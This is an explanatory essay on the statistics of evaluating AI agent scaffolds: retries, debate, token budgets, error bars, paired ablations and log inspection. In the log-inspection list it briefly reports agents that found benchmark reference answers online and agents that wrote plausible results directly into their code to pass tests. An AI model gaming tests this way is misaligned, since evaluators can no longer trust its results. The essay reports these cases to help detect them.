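*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) compared three published coding agents with simple retries on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Reflexion writes a reflection on its failure before it tries again, LDB debugs its code, and LATS searches through alternative solutions. The "retry" baseline calls the model up to five times, stopping once its code passes the example tests in the problem description. "Warming" does the same but raises the temperature, which makes later attempts more varied. The table gives averages over five GPT-4 runs, along with the cost of the whole benchmark.

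| Agent | Accuracy (%) | Cost ($) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 89.6 | 1.93 |
| Retry | 92.0 | 2.51 |
| Warming | 93.2 | 2.45 |
| Reflexion | 87.8 | 3.90 |
| LDB | 93.3 | 6.36 |
| LATS | 88.0 | 134.50 |

LDB matched warming's score at 2.6 times the cost, while LATS scored lower than warming at 55 times the cost. Retries were cheap because the agent repeated only the problems whose example tests it had failed. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet shown whether reflection and debugging help with code, though they said both might help on harder tasks. Such a benefit would be hard to detect on HumanEval because GPT-4 alone was already within about 10 points of the maximum score.

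A checker can contribute more to a score than the component that uses it. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review their answers and try again, for up to two rounds. When retries stopped once the answer matched the known correct one, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark. When the model had to decide for itself whether to stop, accuracy fell to 74.7% on GSM8K and 41.8% on CommonSenseQA.

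Guessing could explain most of the gain on CommonSenseQA. Each question has five options, so a model that answers wrongly and then guesses twice among the remaining four will find the right answer half the time. The model initially got 24.2% of questions wrong, so guessing would add 12.1 points and bring accuracy to 87.9% without any self-correction.

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) found that even with real feedback from a test suite, repairing failed programs did not always beat drawing the same number of fresh ones, especially with small budgets. More recent models seem to do better. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models up to four rounds of repair, and success rates rose by 4.9 to 17.1 points on HumanEval and by 16 to 30 points on MBPP, both sets of short programming problems.

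Those gains are the difference in score between five attempts and one, so they include the benefit of extra attempts. They also include some formatting repairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest gain on HumanEval partly because its written reasoning sometimes prevented the scaffold from extracting the code on the first attempt. Arimbur also compared repair with fresh samples by token use and concluded that repair becomes more advantageous as models improve.

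### Debate and other teams of agents

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) introduced the debate method and acknowledged that it takes more computation than other prompting methods. Its self-consistency baseline used as many answers as the debate had agents. Huang and colleagues reran the debate on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions, with three agents and two rounds, and added self-consistency baselines with more answers.

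| Responses per question | Self-consistency (%) | Debate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5 | – |
| 6 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| 9 | 88.2 | 83.0 |

The full debate scored 0.5 points higher than three sampled answers but 5.2 points lower than nine, the number of responses the debate used.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine published studies to see how common such reversals are. A team of agents beat a single answer from one model in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the lead disappeared against a baseline that sampled several answers. Only about 15 of those 53 leads had been clearly larger than chance. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these counts don't show how often teams help in general.

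One of the audited studies, by Choi and colleagues, makes it possible to separate the effect of debate from the effect of having several answers. Across 14 pairs of model and benchmark, a single answer averaged 67.0%, a vote over five answers 74.7%, and a debate among five agents 71.5%. The debate's apparent gain of 4.5 points therefore combines a gain of about 7.7 from having five answers with a loss of about 3.2 from the debate itself. The vote used the debaters' opening answers, so it required strictly less computation than the debate. Because it also scored higher, the one-sided rule excludes any benefit from the discussion.

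*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared a single agent with five team designs on questions that require several facts. Each had the same budget of thinking tokens, the tokens a model spends on reasoning before it answers. At 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0%, debate 38.0% and a sequential team 37.6%.

With 100 tokens, however, debate led 37.0% to 29.0%. Tran and Kiela discount this result because 100 tokens are too few for useful reasoning. Most of the lead also comes from two Gemini models, for which actual token use may have differed despite equal budgets. A single Gemini call tended to show much less reasoning than its budget allowed, while a team's several calls showed more. An evaluator who matches requested budgets should therefore also log how many tokens each configuration uses.

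Tran and Kiela give a theoretical reason to expect single agents to outperform multi-agent systems. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* the full context, and *M* the messages that agents write from it. The messages can't contain more information about the answer than the context does, so *I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*), and an ideal reader of the context would do at least as well as an ideal reader of the messages. Real models are not ideal readers, so dividing the work may help when a long or noisy context makes a model lose track.

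Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, found both large gains and large losses from using teams of agents across 260 configurations. A team with a central coordinator performed 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, but every team design performed 39% to 70% worse on a planning game. Adding agents tended to reduce performance once the single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

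This study matched its systems only loosely. Kim and colleagues gave each system the same maximum number of iterations, but *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* points out that centrally coordinated teams took 27.7 turns on average and single agents 7.2. The teams used about as many reasoning tokens on average as the single agents, despite taking almost four times as many turns. The extra turns could explain part of the gain on financial analysis but can't explain the losses on planning, so the losses are the safer finding.

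Even when debate scores higher for the same number of tokens, the messages between agents may contribute nothing to the gain. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tested debate on a task that should favour it, because each agent sees only part of the evidence. All five agents see facts that point to a wrong candidate, but the facts that point to the right one are divided among them. Debate chose the right candidate 18.2% of the time. A vote over 30 answers from agents with the same partial views used nearly as many tokens but succeeded only 1.0% of the time, since most agents voted for the wrong candidate.

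A placebo debate, in which each agent received messages about a different question, did better than the real one. Its success rate was 24.8%, about what random guessing among the four candidates would give. The placebo used 48% more tokens, so it isn't a perfect control, but the result suggests that debate beat the vote by disrupting the agents' agreement on the wrong answer rather than by pooling their evidence. A single call given all the evidence succeeded 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens, compared with 23,604 for the debate.

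### Four thousand runs on Kaggle competitions

*Investigating Component Contributions in Multi-Agent ML Systems*, a study from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, ran about 4,000 controlled ablations on machine learning competitions from the website Kaggle. The agent reads the data, writes code that trains a model, runs it, looks at the results and revises, for up to ten iterations. The researchers tested 16 configurations, all using DeepSeek-V3.2, on 75 past competitions and 25 current ones, with three seeds each. The table gives the percentage of past competitions in which the agent's score would have earned a medal.

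| Configuration | Medal rate (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, ten iterations | 52.4 | – |
| One iteration | 18.7 | −33.7 |
| Three agents with fixed roles | 44.1 | −8.3 |
| With memory of past experiments | 53.8 | +1.4 |
| With explicit planning | 53.1 | +0.7 |
| All components | 38.7 | −13.7 |

The small gains from memory and planning could be due to chance (*p* = 0.11 and 0.37), and each component raised token use by about a fifth. The researchers concluded that iterative feedback matters more than any other component.

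But the experiment doesn't separate feedback from extra attempts. The agent with one iteration gets one attempt and no feedback, while the agent with ten gets extra attempts and feedback. In no configuration does the agent write ten fresh drafts without seeing earlier results and then submit the one with the best validation score.

Extra attempts alone could in principle account for the whole gain. If each draft independently had an 18.7% chance of a medal, the best of three would earn one 46.3% of the time, more than the 38.4% that the agent reached with three iterations. Real drafts would do worse, because some competitions are much harder than others and the agent couldn't always identify its best draft. One logged run also provides some direct evidence that feedback helped. The agent ran out of graphics memory, read the error message, reduced its batch size and succeeded, whereas a fresh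 draft might have repeated the mistake.

The feedback also included scores from the public leaderboard. The study used rank on that leaderboard to grade the current competitions, so ten iterations gave the agent more chances to see its grade. For a fair comparison, an agent writing a set of fresh drafts would need the same access to leaderboard scores.

The finding against teams is much stronger, and it holds up when the comparison uses tokens in place of iterations:

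| Configuration | Tokens (millions) | Medal rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Team, three iterations | 2.90 | 29.1 |
| Single agent, ten iterations | 3.52 | 52.4 |
| Team, five iterations | 4.69 | 36.2 |
| Team, ten iterations | 7.36 | 44.1 |

A team with five iterations used a third more tokens than the single agent with ten and scored 16.2 points lower. At equal iterations the loss was only 8.3 points, so matching by iterations had flattered the team. (Elsewhere the study gives 17.6 million tokens for the single agent. The comparison assumes that the figures in the table at least share one method of counting.)

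The result applies to one team design, in which an explorer, a builder and an evaluator pass files to each other. In 12% of team runs, the agents used different names for the same file, which a stricter scaffold could prevent.

### Similar scores at very different costs

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a benchmark of command-line work. Their main measure of token use is the total number of tokens a configuration used, including those used on failures, divided by the number of tasks it solved.

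| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus: pass rate (%) | Tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5: pass rate (%) | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48 | 28,142 | 38 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50 | 841,201 | 46 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50 | 1,147,740 | 46 | 1,546,977 |

OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, while pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points. With only 50 tasks, the true pass rates may differ by more than was measured. The confidence interval for the 8-point gap runs from 0 to 18 points.

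The factor of 40 is also doubtful. Goose's figures work out to roughly 550 to 750 tokens per turn, which seems too few for an agent that rereads its instructions and history each time. Goose reports only a single total, while the totals for the other two scaffolds include cached input. Vats and Golev consider the ratio robust but also list differences in token accounting as a possible cause. OpenHands-SDK and OpenCode use the same accounting, so comparing them is safer. They had identical pass rates, and OpenCode used 1.4 to 1.8 times as many tokens per solved task.

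*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found a difference of similar size on more than 600 coding tasks. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, although its accuracy barely changed. GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in every scaffold. A component's effect on token use, like its effect on the score, can depend on the model.

### Plotting score against budget

Matching configurations at the bare agent's usual compute budget can hide the benefit of a component designed to make extra compute useful. For example, a bare agent may gain nothing from a tenfold budget because it repeats the same mistakes, but adding a memory component might let it use that budget well.

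This objection is right about any comparison at a single budget. The answer is to run both configurations at several budgets and plot the scores. Suppose the results are:

| Budget | Bare agent (%) | With memory (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 36 |
| 2 | 44 | 44 |
| 4 | 45 | 52 |
| 8 | 45 | 58 |

Memory lowers the score by 4 points at the smallest budget and raises it by 13 at the largest. A developer who compared the agent with memory at budget 8 to the bare agent at budget 1 would report a gain of 18 points, but the bare agent would gain 5 of those from the larger budget alone. The other 13 can be credited to memory, because the bare agent had stopped improving. An honest report would also state that memory helps only at budgets above 2.

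Debate had the opposite result in the experiment by Huang and colleagues. When the number of responses rose from six to nine, self-consistency gained 2.9 points and debate gained nothing. At least on those questions, debate did not benefit from the extra compute.

The curve for the bare agent should show the best simple use of each budget, whether that is retries, voting or longer reasoning. Any baseline an evaluator tests gives only a lower limit on what a simple agent could achieve, so a component's measured credit could shrink if someone finds a better baseline.

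A new component also has to beat mixtures of baselines in its price range. Kapoor and colleagues tested an "escalation" agent that starts with a cheap model and moves to more expensive ones after failures. It scored 85.0% for $0.27. Sending about three quarters of the problems to warming and the rest to escalation would give an expected 91.2% for $1.93. GPT-4 alone scored 89.6% for the same cost.

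Evaluators need to set the budgets before the runs start. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as the median solved run with the same model and scaffold, because agents that got stuck kept going. Sorting finished runs by the compute they used would therefore make extra compute look harmful even if a larger budget would have helped.

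## Chance, selection and faulty runs

An agent's score usually varies between runs, even on the same budget, so a new component can seem to help by chance, especially if it was chosen as the best of many versions. Testing on more tasks reduces this risk, but it does not correct for a tool that crashes in only one arm of the experiment or for test items that have leaked into the prompt.

### Error bars

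If an agent solves a share *p* of *n* independent tasks, the standard error of that share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This is the typical distance between the measured score and the score the agent would get on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. For an agent that solves 60% of 50 tasks, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/50) = 0.069, or about 7 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from 46% to 74%. Halving the standard error requires four times as many tasks.

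*Evaluating System Design Choices in Biomedical AI Agents* reports an ablation of Biomni, an agent for biomedical research, on the 50 questions of BixBench-Verified-50, a bioinformatics benchmark. The researchers varied a retriever, which selects tools for the task, and a critic, which reviews the agent's work. Across six configurations of the two components and two models, the best result was 60%, from GPT-4.1 with the retriever and a critic at the end of the run. But an agent that would solve only half of such questions in the long run has about a one-in-ten chance of scoring 60% or more on 50 of them. The researchers call their evidence preliminary, and 50 questions are too few to support a stronger claim.

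The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. According to *Skill-Augmented Frontier Agents Nearly Saturate BixBench-Verified-50*, GPT-5.5 with two sets of added skills and web access solved 49 of the same 50 questions. For that score, the formula gives an upper limit of 102%. Wilson's method, which works better at extreme rates, gives an interval from about 90% to just under 100%. Adding another component to that agent could also gain at most one more question.

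Leaderboards often have too few tasks to separate neighbouring entries. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) tested 9 models on 9 agent benchmarks for about $40,000, and they could afford only one run for most configurations. On *TAU-bench Airline*, the leaderboard's page for the airline part of τ-bench, the top eight entries range from 48% to 56%, a gap of four tasks out of 50. Kapoor and colleagues were surprised that more reasoning effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. But if effort made no difference, about half of the comparisons would show lower accuracy and a few would tie, so the count is not evidence that extra reasoning does harm.

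### Paired comparisons

Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks without a component and 58 with it. If the two scores came from separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be 7 points, and the 95% interval would be 8 ± 14 points.

An ablation normally runs both versions on the same tasks, which allows a sharper comparison. Many tasks are easy or hard for both versions and carry no information about the component. Suppose both versions solve 43 tasks and both fail 35. Another 15 are solved only with the component and 7 only without it. Write *b* for the 15 and *c* for the 7. The difference is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is

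√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n* = √(22 − 0.64)/100 = 0.046.

The interval is now 8 ± 9 points, from −1 to 17. Pairing has reduced the uncertainty by a third without requiring more data, but the results are still consistent with the component having no effect. A fair coin tossed 22 times would split at least as unevenly as 15 to 7 about 13% of the time.

The same reasoning gives the number of tasks an experiment needs. Let *q* be the share of tasks whose outcome changes, in either direction, and *d* the component's true effect. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% level, the experiment needs about

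*n* = 7.85 × (*q* − *d*²)/*d*²

tasks. If a fifth of the tasks change outcome, detecting a 5-point effect takes about 620 tasks, more than the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. A 10-point effect takes about 150 tasks and a 2-point effect about 3,900. With 50 questions, as in the Biomni ablation, only effects of roughly 16 points or more are likely to show up.

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Meta-Skills for Agent Harness Design in Test-Time AI4AI*, published paired intervals for the effects of removing scaffold components. In their system, one model builds a scaffold for each task and a second model works inside it. They tested it on 292 tasks from NewtonBench, in which an agent runs simulated experiments and submits the physical law behind the results. They then froze the scaffolds and reran every task without the controller, which sets the phases of the work and the tools available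 in each. In another test, they removed both the memory and the rules for what stays in context. The table gives the leave-one-out effects in points, with 95% intervals.

| Model | Full scaffold (%) | Controller | Memory and context rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 68.8 | +13.4 (8.2 to 18.5) | +2.1 (−3.1 to 7.5) |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 63.7 | +4.8 (−0.7 to 10.3) | +4.1 (−1.0 to 9.3) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.7 | +1.0 (−4.1 to 6.5) | −3.4 (−8.9 to 2.1) |

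Only one of the six intervals excludes zero. Qian and colleagues conclude that controllers generally help, because all three models scored lower without them, but the evidence is good only for Gemini. The experiment was too small to settle the other cases. The widths of the intervals imply that 20% to 23% of tasks changed outcome in each removal, and at that rate an experiment with 292 tasks can reliably detect only effects of about 7 points or more. If a controller raised Qwen's score by 5 points, the experiment would often have missed it.

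The controller's value seems to depend on the model. Its effect was 12.3 points larger for Gemini than for GPT-OSS-120B, with a standard error of about 3.8 if the errors for the two models are independent. The difference needs its own test because two effects don't necessarily differ just because one interval in the table excludes zero and another includes it.

### Tasks, runs and wordings

Repeating an experiment reduces some kinds of error and leaves others untouched. If an evaluator runs each of *n* tasks *k* times, spread evenly over *w* wordings of the prompt, the variance of the average score is roughly

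σ²(task)/*n* + σ²(run)/(*nk*) + σ²(wording)/*w*.

The first term reflects the choice of tasks, the second the randomness of single runs, and the third the choice of wording. (The formula ignores wordings that suit some tasks better than others.)

An agent that solves half of its 50 tasks 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time averages 60%. One run per task gives a standard error of 6.9 points. Three runs per task reduce it to 5.3, and no number of runs can bring it below 4.2, because the remaining error comes from having only these 50 tasks. An evaluator who treats the 150 results from three runs per task as 150 independent tasks will calculate 4.0 points, which is lower than even unlimited runs could achieve. Averaging the runs of each task first and then calculating the error across tasks avoids this mistake. A bootstrap, which estimates error by drawing new samples from the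 data at random, should likewise draw whole tasks with all their runs, as Starace did in the GAIA study.

A paired comparison cancels out differences in difficulty between tasks, so the task term reflects how much the component's effect varies from task to task. A developer who cares only about these tasks can drop the term, but anyone making a claim about similar tasks has to include it.

The error bars in *HeurekaBench* (2026) cover only part of the uncertainty. The researchers removed Biomni's retriever and ran the agent three times on 12 open-ended questions, grading answers from 1 to 5. The average fell from 2.15 to 1.56 with GPT-OSS-120B and from 1.92 to 1.80 with Qwen3-235B. They call both drops significant. The reported spreads are 0.09 and 0.22 for GPT-OSS and 0.13 and 0.07 for Qwen, so Qwen's drop is no larger than the differences between runs. The spreads also don't account for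 the choice of questions, and a different set could easily have changed either result.

Wording is the easiest term to forget. If an evaluator tests only one version of a planner's prompt (*w* = 1), adding tasks or runs does not reduce the error from that choice. Testing five paraphrases would cut it by more than half. The random seed also needs to be varied. When Liu averaged over ten seeds, an apparent gain from reflection became a small loss.

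### Picking the winner

If a developer tests six equally good configurations and each score has a standard error of 4 points, the highest score will on average be about 5 points (1.27 standard errors) above the true value. The average excess is 0.56 standard errors with two configurations and 1.87 with 20.

The 60% in the Biomni ablation probably includes some of this luck. If the six settings were equally good and a fifth of the questions changed outcome between any two of them, each score would have about 4.5 points of independent error. The best of the six would then look almost 6 points above average. The headline comparison for ReAct uses the best of six prompts for each method, which inflates the scores on both sides.

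Selection can also make a useless component look necessary. A developer who picks the best of six configurations, removes a component and compares the new score with the winning run will see a drop of about 5 points even if the component does nothing, because the winning score was partly luck. Running the full configuration again alongside the removals prevents this. Qian and colleagues compared both removals with the run behind their headline result. Their results table lists only two versions of the method, so the bias should be small, but a fresh run would have eliminated it.

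The standard way to protect the score itself is to choose a configuration on one set of tasks and measure it on held-out tasks, which had no part in the choice. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Asclepius* with an agent that manages a simulated emergency department. Each six-hour shift has 12 patients, and a language model grades each patient's care from 1 to 5 on diagnosis, critical actions, timeliness and disposition (whether the patient goes home, to a ward or elsewhere).

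Yuan and colleagues added three components to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6: an operating manual, a library of treatment knowledge, and a set of subagents for triage, diagnosis and treatment. A second agent rewrote the manual ten times after reading the records of earlier shifts. The researchers used six shifts to rewrite the manual and choose the best version, and held out four more. The table shows how much the overall score changed when they added each component to the baseline agent.

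| Added to the baseline | Six search shifts | Four held-out shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten manual | +0.27 | +0.04 |
| Treatment library | +0.12 | +0.13 |
| Subagents | −0.05 | +0.19 |
| All three | +0.36 | +0.19 |

The manual was the best single component on the search shifts and the worst on the held-out ones, while the subagents went from worst to best. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the manual had partly adapted to the search shifts, which is plausible because they had selected it on those shifts. But the subagents' instructions came from the original manual and stayed fixed, so they could not have adapted, and their gain still changed by 0.24, about as much as the manual's. Chance, or a different mix of patients, can evidently cause a change of that size. The reversal is therefore weak evidence of overfitting, but it is a good reason not to trust a ranking of components based on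 the data used to tune them.

Running more tests also makes a false positive more likely. If none of 20 effects is real, 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one *p*-value below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 20 would need *p* < 0.0025. The controller's effect for Gemini on NewtonBench easily meets this standard, since it is about five standard errors from zero. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It sorts the *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × its rank/*m*, and accepts that result and all those before it. On average, at most 5% of the accepted findings should be false.

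Yuan and colleagues applied this method to 20 comparisons over all ten shifts. The manual was the only single component whose gains passed, at +0.38 for critical actions and +0.34 for timeliness. But six of the ten shifts had been used to choose the manual, and correcting for the number of tests doesn't remove the bias this introduces. On the held-out shifts alone, the gains were 0.14 and 0.04. When they added the manual to an agent that already had the other two components, the overall score on held-out shifts rose by only 0.02 (*p* = 0.88).

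Their main claim, which is more careful, is that the score for critical actions on held-out shifts rose by 0.63 with all three components (*p* = 0.024). This is decent evidence if they chose critical actions as the main outcome in advance. If it was just the best of the five scores they tested, the threshold for the smallest *p*-value would be 0.01, which this result misses.

The effective sample is also smaller than 48 patients. Patients in one shift compete for the same beds, nurses and attention, and each configuration went through each shift once, so the held-out evidence comes from four runs of each configuration. The full agent had the higher overall score in all four shifts, by 0.06 to 0.31. Gains were similar when four other models graded the records of all ten shifts, so a quirk of the original grader is an unlikely explanation. But regrading the same runs doesn't measure how much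 the scores would vary if the shifts were run again.

### The GAIA study

Starace registered hypotheses and an analysis plan before comparing three scaffolds on GAIA, which makes it harder to pick flattering results afterwards. Five models each tried 53 easier and 86 harder questions three times with each scaffold, making 6,255 runs in total. The first scaffold was ReAct. In the second, a planner writes the next steps, an actor carries them out, and a rater decides whether the answer is good enough. In the third, a planner writes one plan and an executor follows it. The table gives success rates on the harder questions, counting runs that ended in an error as failures. The last two columns give the gap in points between the best and worst scaffold, first counting runs that hit a particular software fault as failures and then dropping those runs.

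| Model | ReAct (%) | Planner, actor, rater (%) | Planner, then executor (%) | Gap, counted | Gap, dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 42.6 | 22.5 | 20.2 | 26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 62.0 | 59.7 | 9.7 | 22.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 69.8 | 65.5 | 14.0 | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

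The fault was a serialization defect, a failure to convert data between two programs. Midway through the experiment, Anthropic's servers began returning an error code that Anthropic's Python library didn't recognise. The code meant the model had tried to fetch a web page whose address was no longer in its context. The library couldn't parse the reply, and the scaffold sent the malformed result back with its next request. The server rejected that request, and the run ended.

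Starace flagged 314 runs for this fault. All of them used Claude models with one of the two planning scaffolds, probably because ReAct had a different web tool. For Opus on the harder questions, the fault affected 96 of 516 runs with the planning scaffolds and none of the 258 with ReAct. It therefore lowered only the planning scaffolds' scores, and dropping the flagged runs widened the gap from 14 points to 28.

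The study's headline figure of 28 points is probably too high. Dropping the flagged runs assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the rest. The fault arose after the scaffold had cleared old material from a long context, so it probably affected long runs on hard questions, leaving an easier set. It is safer to calculate limits. With the planner, actor and rater, Opus had 180 successes and 43 flagged runs out of 258. Without the fault, its score would have been between 69.8%, if all 43 had failed, and 86.4%, if all had succeeded. Its lead over ReAct would therefore have been between 14 and 31 points, before allowing for chance.

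Some flagged runs may even belong among the failures. Starace patched the library before the third attempt, but 242 of the 314 flagged runs come from that attempt. According to an appendix, the patched library accepted the code, and the agent's loop then stopped at the tool error. A scaffold that stops after one failed web request has a weakness of its own, and dropping those runs hides it. Rerunning the flagged questions would have helped settle whether the runs were failures, but none got a clean rerun.

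How these runs are treated also affects the conclusions about the hypotheses. Starace predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, and rejected this partly because Opus had the largest gap on the harder questions. When flagged runs are counted as failures, Haiku has the largest gap. Starace also predicted that writing a plan first would help most on questions with attached documents. Of ten comparisons, only Opus on the easier questions supported this, with an advantage of 14 points, which disappeared when Starace dropped the flagged runs. The fault probably lowered scores on web questions, making the document questions look better by comparison.

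The gap between the best and worst of several scores can't be negative, because the two are picked by their scores, so an interval for the gap that excludes zero is only weak evidence of a real difference. On this test, three equally good scaffolds would show a gap of about 4 points by chance. GPT-5.5's gap is 5.8 points, which Starace treats as borderline evidence of an effect, though the intervals for all three pairwise differences include zero.

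The other reason to distrust comparisons with ReAct is that it had different tools. This may also explain why it made 22 tool calls per harder question, while the other two made 9 and 6, since browsing page by page takes more calls than searching.

The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, and the study's most reliable result is that the better one differed between Haiku and Gemini. On the harder questions, Haiku scored 20 points lower with the single plan than with the planner, actor and rater (95% interval 12 to 29), or 26 points lower with flagged runs dropped. Gemini, which had no faulty runs, scored 11 points higher with the single plan (interval 4 to 19). Starace ran all five models with their reasoning modes off, contrary to the registered plan, so the result may not hold for the models as people normally use them.

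### Test items in the prompt

Test items leaked into a scaffold can produce a large, repeatable gain that error bars will not reveal. Kapoor and colleagues first ran the airline tasks of τ-bench with the official repository's few-shot scaffold, which adds worked examples to the prompt. After spending about $1,000 on runs, they found through automated log analysis that the examples file contained test items. They excluded all results from that scaffold, which was withdrawn from the leaderboard in December 2025.

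An ordinary ablation of those examples would have been misleading. Removing them would probably have lowered the score, and further seeds and paired tests would only have confirmed the drop. Held-out tasks would not have helped either, unless someone had checked them against the file. A placebo control with examples of the same kind and length, written for tasks outside the test, could have exposed the problem. A simple search of the prompts for test items could also have exposed it.

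### What to look for in the logs

Log inspection has to cover successes as well as failures, because leaks and shortcuts turn up among the successes and faults mostly among the failures. It also has to count problems separately for each configuration, since a fault that strikes every arm equally does far less damage to a comparison than one that strikes a single arm. The main things to look for are:

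- **Runs that ended for outside reasons.** In the GAIA study, Anthropic's servers rejected 1,446 requests because the account had run out of credit, and a content filter repeatedly blocked a question about a Michael Jackson song. Kapoor and colleagues warn that an agent that hits a rate limit may fail silently and get a wrong mark.
- **Failures that the scaffold caused.** Of 33 GAIA runs that overflowed the model's context, 27 used Haiku with the planner, actor and rater. Managing the context is the scaffold's job, so these should count against it.
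- **Test material in the prompt, the examples or the memory files.** The search should include every call inside the scaffold.
- **Answers from outside the task.** On AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research tasks, Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which an agent had located the reference answer online. On two science benchmarks, some agents had written plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests.
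- **Conflicting instructions.** AssistantBench tells agents to return a blank answer if they can't find the information, while the scaffold told them to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models returned an explanation, which the grader treated as a wrong answer.
- **A different model behind the same name.** One provider switched its DeepSeek R1 endpoint to a newer version without changing the name. Runs from before and after such a switch can't serve as two arms of one ablation.
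- **Whether the component ran at all.** A planner that the agent never called can't have caused a gain.

When something outside the agent causes a faulty run, an evaluator should rerun the task and apply the same rule to every arm. Starace's retry script followed a sound principle because it repeated runs that ended in errors but never runs that ended in wrong answers.

Language models can read far more logs than people can, but they miss some problems. Kapoor and colleagues had people check samples of the flagged runs on three benchmarks, and between 87% and 100% of the flags were correct. They didn't measure how many problems the model missed, so a log without flags may still contain a leak.

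Logs also can't replace an ablation. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents that checked their results were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. The checking may not have caused the success, because an agent may be more likely to check its work when it already has a promising answer. To find out whether a checking component raises the score, someone has to run the same tasks with and without it.

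## Re-tuning after removal, and transfer to other models

Suppose a coding agent has a planner that tracks finished steps, so its memory file stores only facts about the code. The agent solves 60% of its tasks. When the developer removes the planner, the score falls to 45% because the agent now has no record of its progress. The developer then changes one instruction so that the memory file records progress too, and the score rises to 59%.

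The score dropped to 45% in a frozen ablation, which removes a component and leaves everything else as the developer tuned it for the full system. It was 59% in a re-tuned ablation, which re-tunes the remaining parts after the removal. The planner's credit is 15 points in the frozen ablation and 1 point in the re-tuned one.

Both figures are correct, but they apply to different situations. A team that must switch off the planner immediately because of a security flaw should expect to lose 15 points, while a team designing a new agent can do almost as well without a planner.

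Write *t* for the settings tuned for the full system, and *t*′ for the settings tuned after the removal of component *c*. Then:

- frozen loss = *f*(*N*, *t*) − *f*(*N* without *c*, *t*)
- re-tuned loss = *f*(*N*, *t*) − *f*(*N* without *c*, *t*′)

If the developer can fall back on the old settings, re-tuning after removing a component can't lower the score on the tasks used for tuning. The drop in score from the removal is therefore no larger on those tasks with re-tuning than with the settings frozen, apart from noise. This isn't guaranteed if the tuning starts from scratch or if the score comes from new tasks.

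### Removing parts of a finished scaffold

In *Harness²*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a frozen ablation on an agent whose scaffold another model had rewritten. The agent used Gemini 3.5 Flash in the OpenCode scaffold. For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 read the agent's earlier runs, proposed changes to the scaffold, tried them out and combined the promising ones. On the 100 test tasks of WorkBuddy-Bench, a benchmark of coding, web and office work, the rewriting raised the average score from 72.4 to 80.8.

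The researchers then removed one group of components at a time without repeating the rewriting. Skills are written procedures that the agent loads when needed, and scripts are small programs it can run.

| Scaffold | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten scaffold | 80.8 | – |
| Without prompt components | 79.3 | 1.5 |
| Without scripts | 77.1 | 3.7 |
| Without skills | 75.5 | 5.3 |
| Original scaffold | 72.4 | 8.4 |

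Xu and colleagues state that the test measures what the components contribute to the finished scaffold, not whether Claude could have compensated if skills had been unavailable from the start.

The measured losses could be too large. The rewriting instructions require the system prompt or the standing rules to name every skill and say when to load it. If those lines remained after the skills were removed, the agent was being told to load skills that no longer existed. Fan and colleagues avoided this problem by removing everything related to planning at once.

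The study's headline score of 80.8 was achieved by having a model choose the best of several finished outputs for each task. If the stripped scaffolds produced only one output per task, part of each loss in score comes from the missing selection step. Rerunning the intact scaffold under the same conditions as the stripped ones would settle this.

### Repeating the search after each removal

*Building Agent Harnesses for Scientific Curation from Multimodal Sources* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes a case with re-tuning. Its agent, Beaver, reads papers on Alzheimer's disease trials and enters the results in a table. An automated search improves Beaver's scaffold by finding the weakest stage, proposing a patch, testing it on eight papers and keeping it if the score rises. The final score, from 0 to 100, measures agreement with a table that experts made for 23 papers.

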